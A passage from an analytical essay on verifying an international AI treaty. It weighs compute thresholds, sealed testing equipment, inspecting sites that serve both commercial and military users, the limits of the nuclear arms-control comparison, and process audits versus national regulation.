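This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, made worse because the technology improves while the treaty is in force. The main proposed solution is to run the tests inside sealed equipment and release only whether the company passed. That could protect a model's parameters and code if the equipment is secure, but it would do less to hide the timing and size of runs. Daley wants inspected companies and governments to be able to confirm what a monitor has collected, kept and passed on, but says it is a matter of conjecture whether this can work against a determined state.

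A high threshold would partly protect companies' confidential information. A company that trains two or three models a year above 10^27 operations would file two or three declarations, from which a rival could learn little beyond what the agreement is meant to reveal. MIRI's much lower limits would produce continual records from ordinary research.

### Civilian industry and rival states

Panda and McKeon distinguish between checking civilian industry and checking a rival state. Past regimes mostly did one or the other. Nuclear safeguards mainly covered civilian plants, and the US–Soviet treaties covered a rival's missiles.

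An AI agreement would have to do both at the same sites, because one cluster may serve paying customers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for the harder case, in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users might all help their government deceive inspectors. Ordinary commercial security assumes at least some of those parties are honest.

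The MIRI draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automatic monitoring there. This is a sensible concession to military secrecy, but it means using the least-proven methods at the sites a rival would most suspect. An agreement that excluded military sites would be easier to check, but a government could then move its most important training runs into them.

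### Doubts about the nuclear comparison

Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and 8 kilograms is as dangerous today as it was in 1970, but a given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Stealing plutonium also reduces the amount left behind, while copying a model leaves the original in place. Some nuclear treaties depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. If a lead in AI might become permanent, the leading country has less reason to give its rival any warning.

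Supporters can reply that the comparison is about methods, and that chips are easier to count than computations. Counting is also easier because few companies make advanced processors or the special memory that AI chips need. It is more like declaring centrifuge manufacture under the Additional Protocol than like weighing plutonium. This reply is convincing for new chips but less so for the millions already in use, and it does not give the leading country a reason to take part. A serious accident might provide one, as the Cuban Missile Crisis made the United States and the Soviet Union more willing to cooperate.

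### Auditing the process

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident about verification. They argue that governments can constrain the process of developing and deploying frontier AI in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". Such audits could catch some of what a compute threshold misses. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company had tested a model before release, however little compute its training used. But the auditor would need access to the company's work, so Daley's objection would apply in full if the auditor reported to a foreign government. The same is true of Pachocki's proposed limits on capability.

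One way to reduce that exposure is to leave most of the checking to national regulators. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column from autumn 2026, recommends binding national laws, shared thresholds for testing and compulsory reports of incidents across borders. It would reserve compute-based international inspection for the most capable systems. Foreign inspectors would then visit only a few very large sites, where the scale calculation most favours them. Twenty countries and the European Union have called for something similar, possibly with a global oversight body, but the United States and China did not sign.
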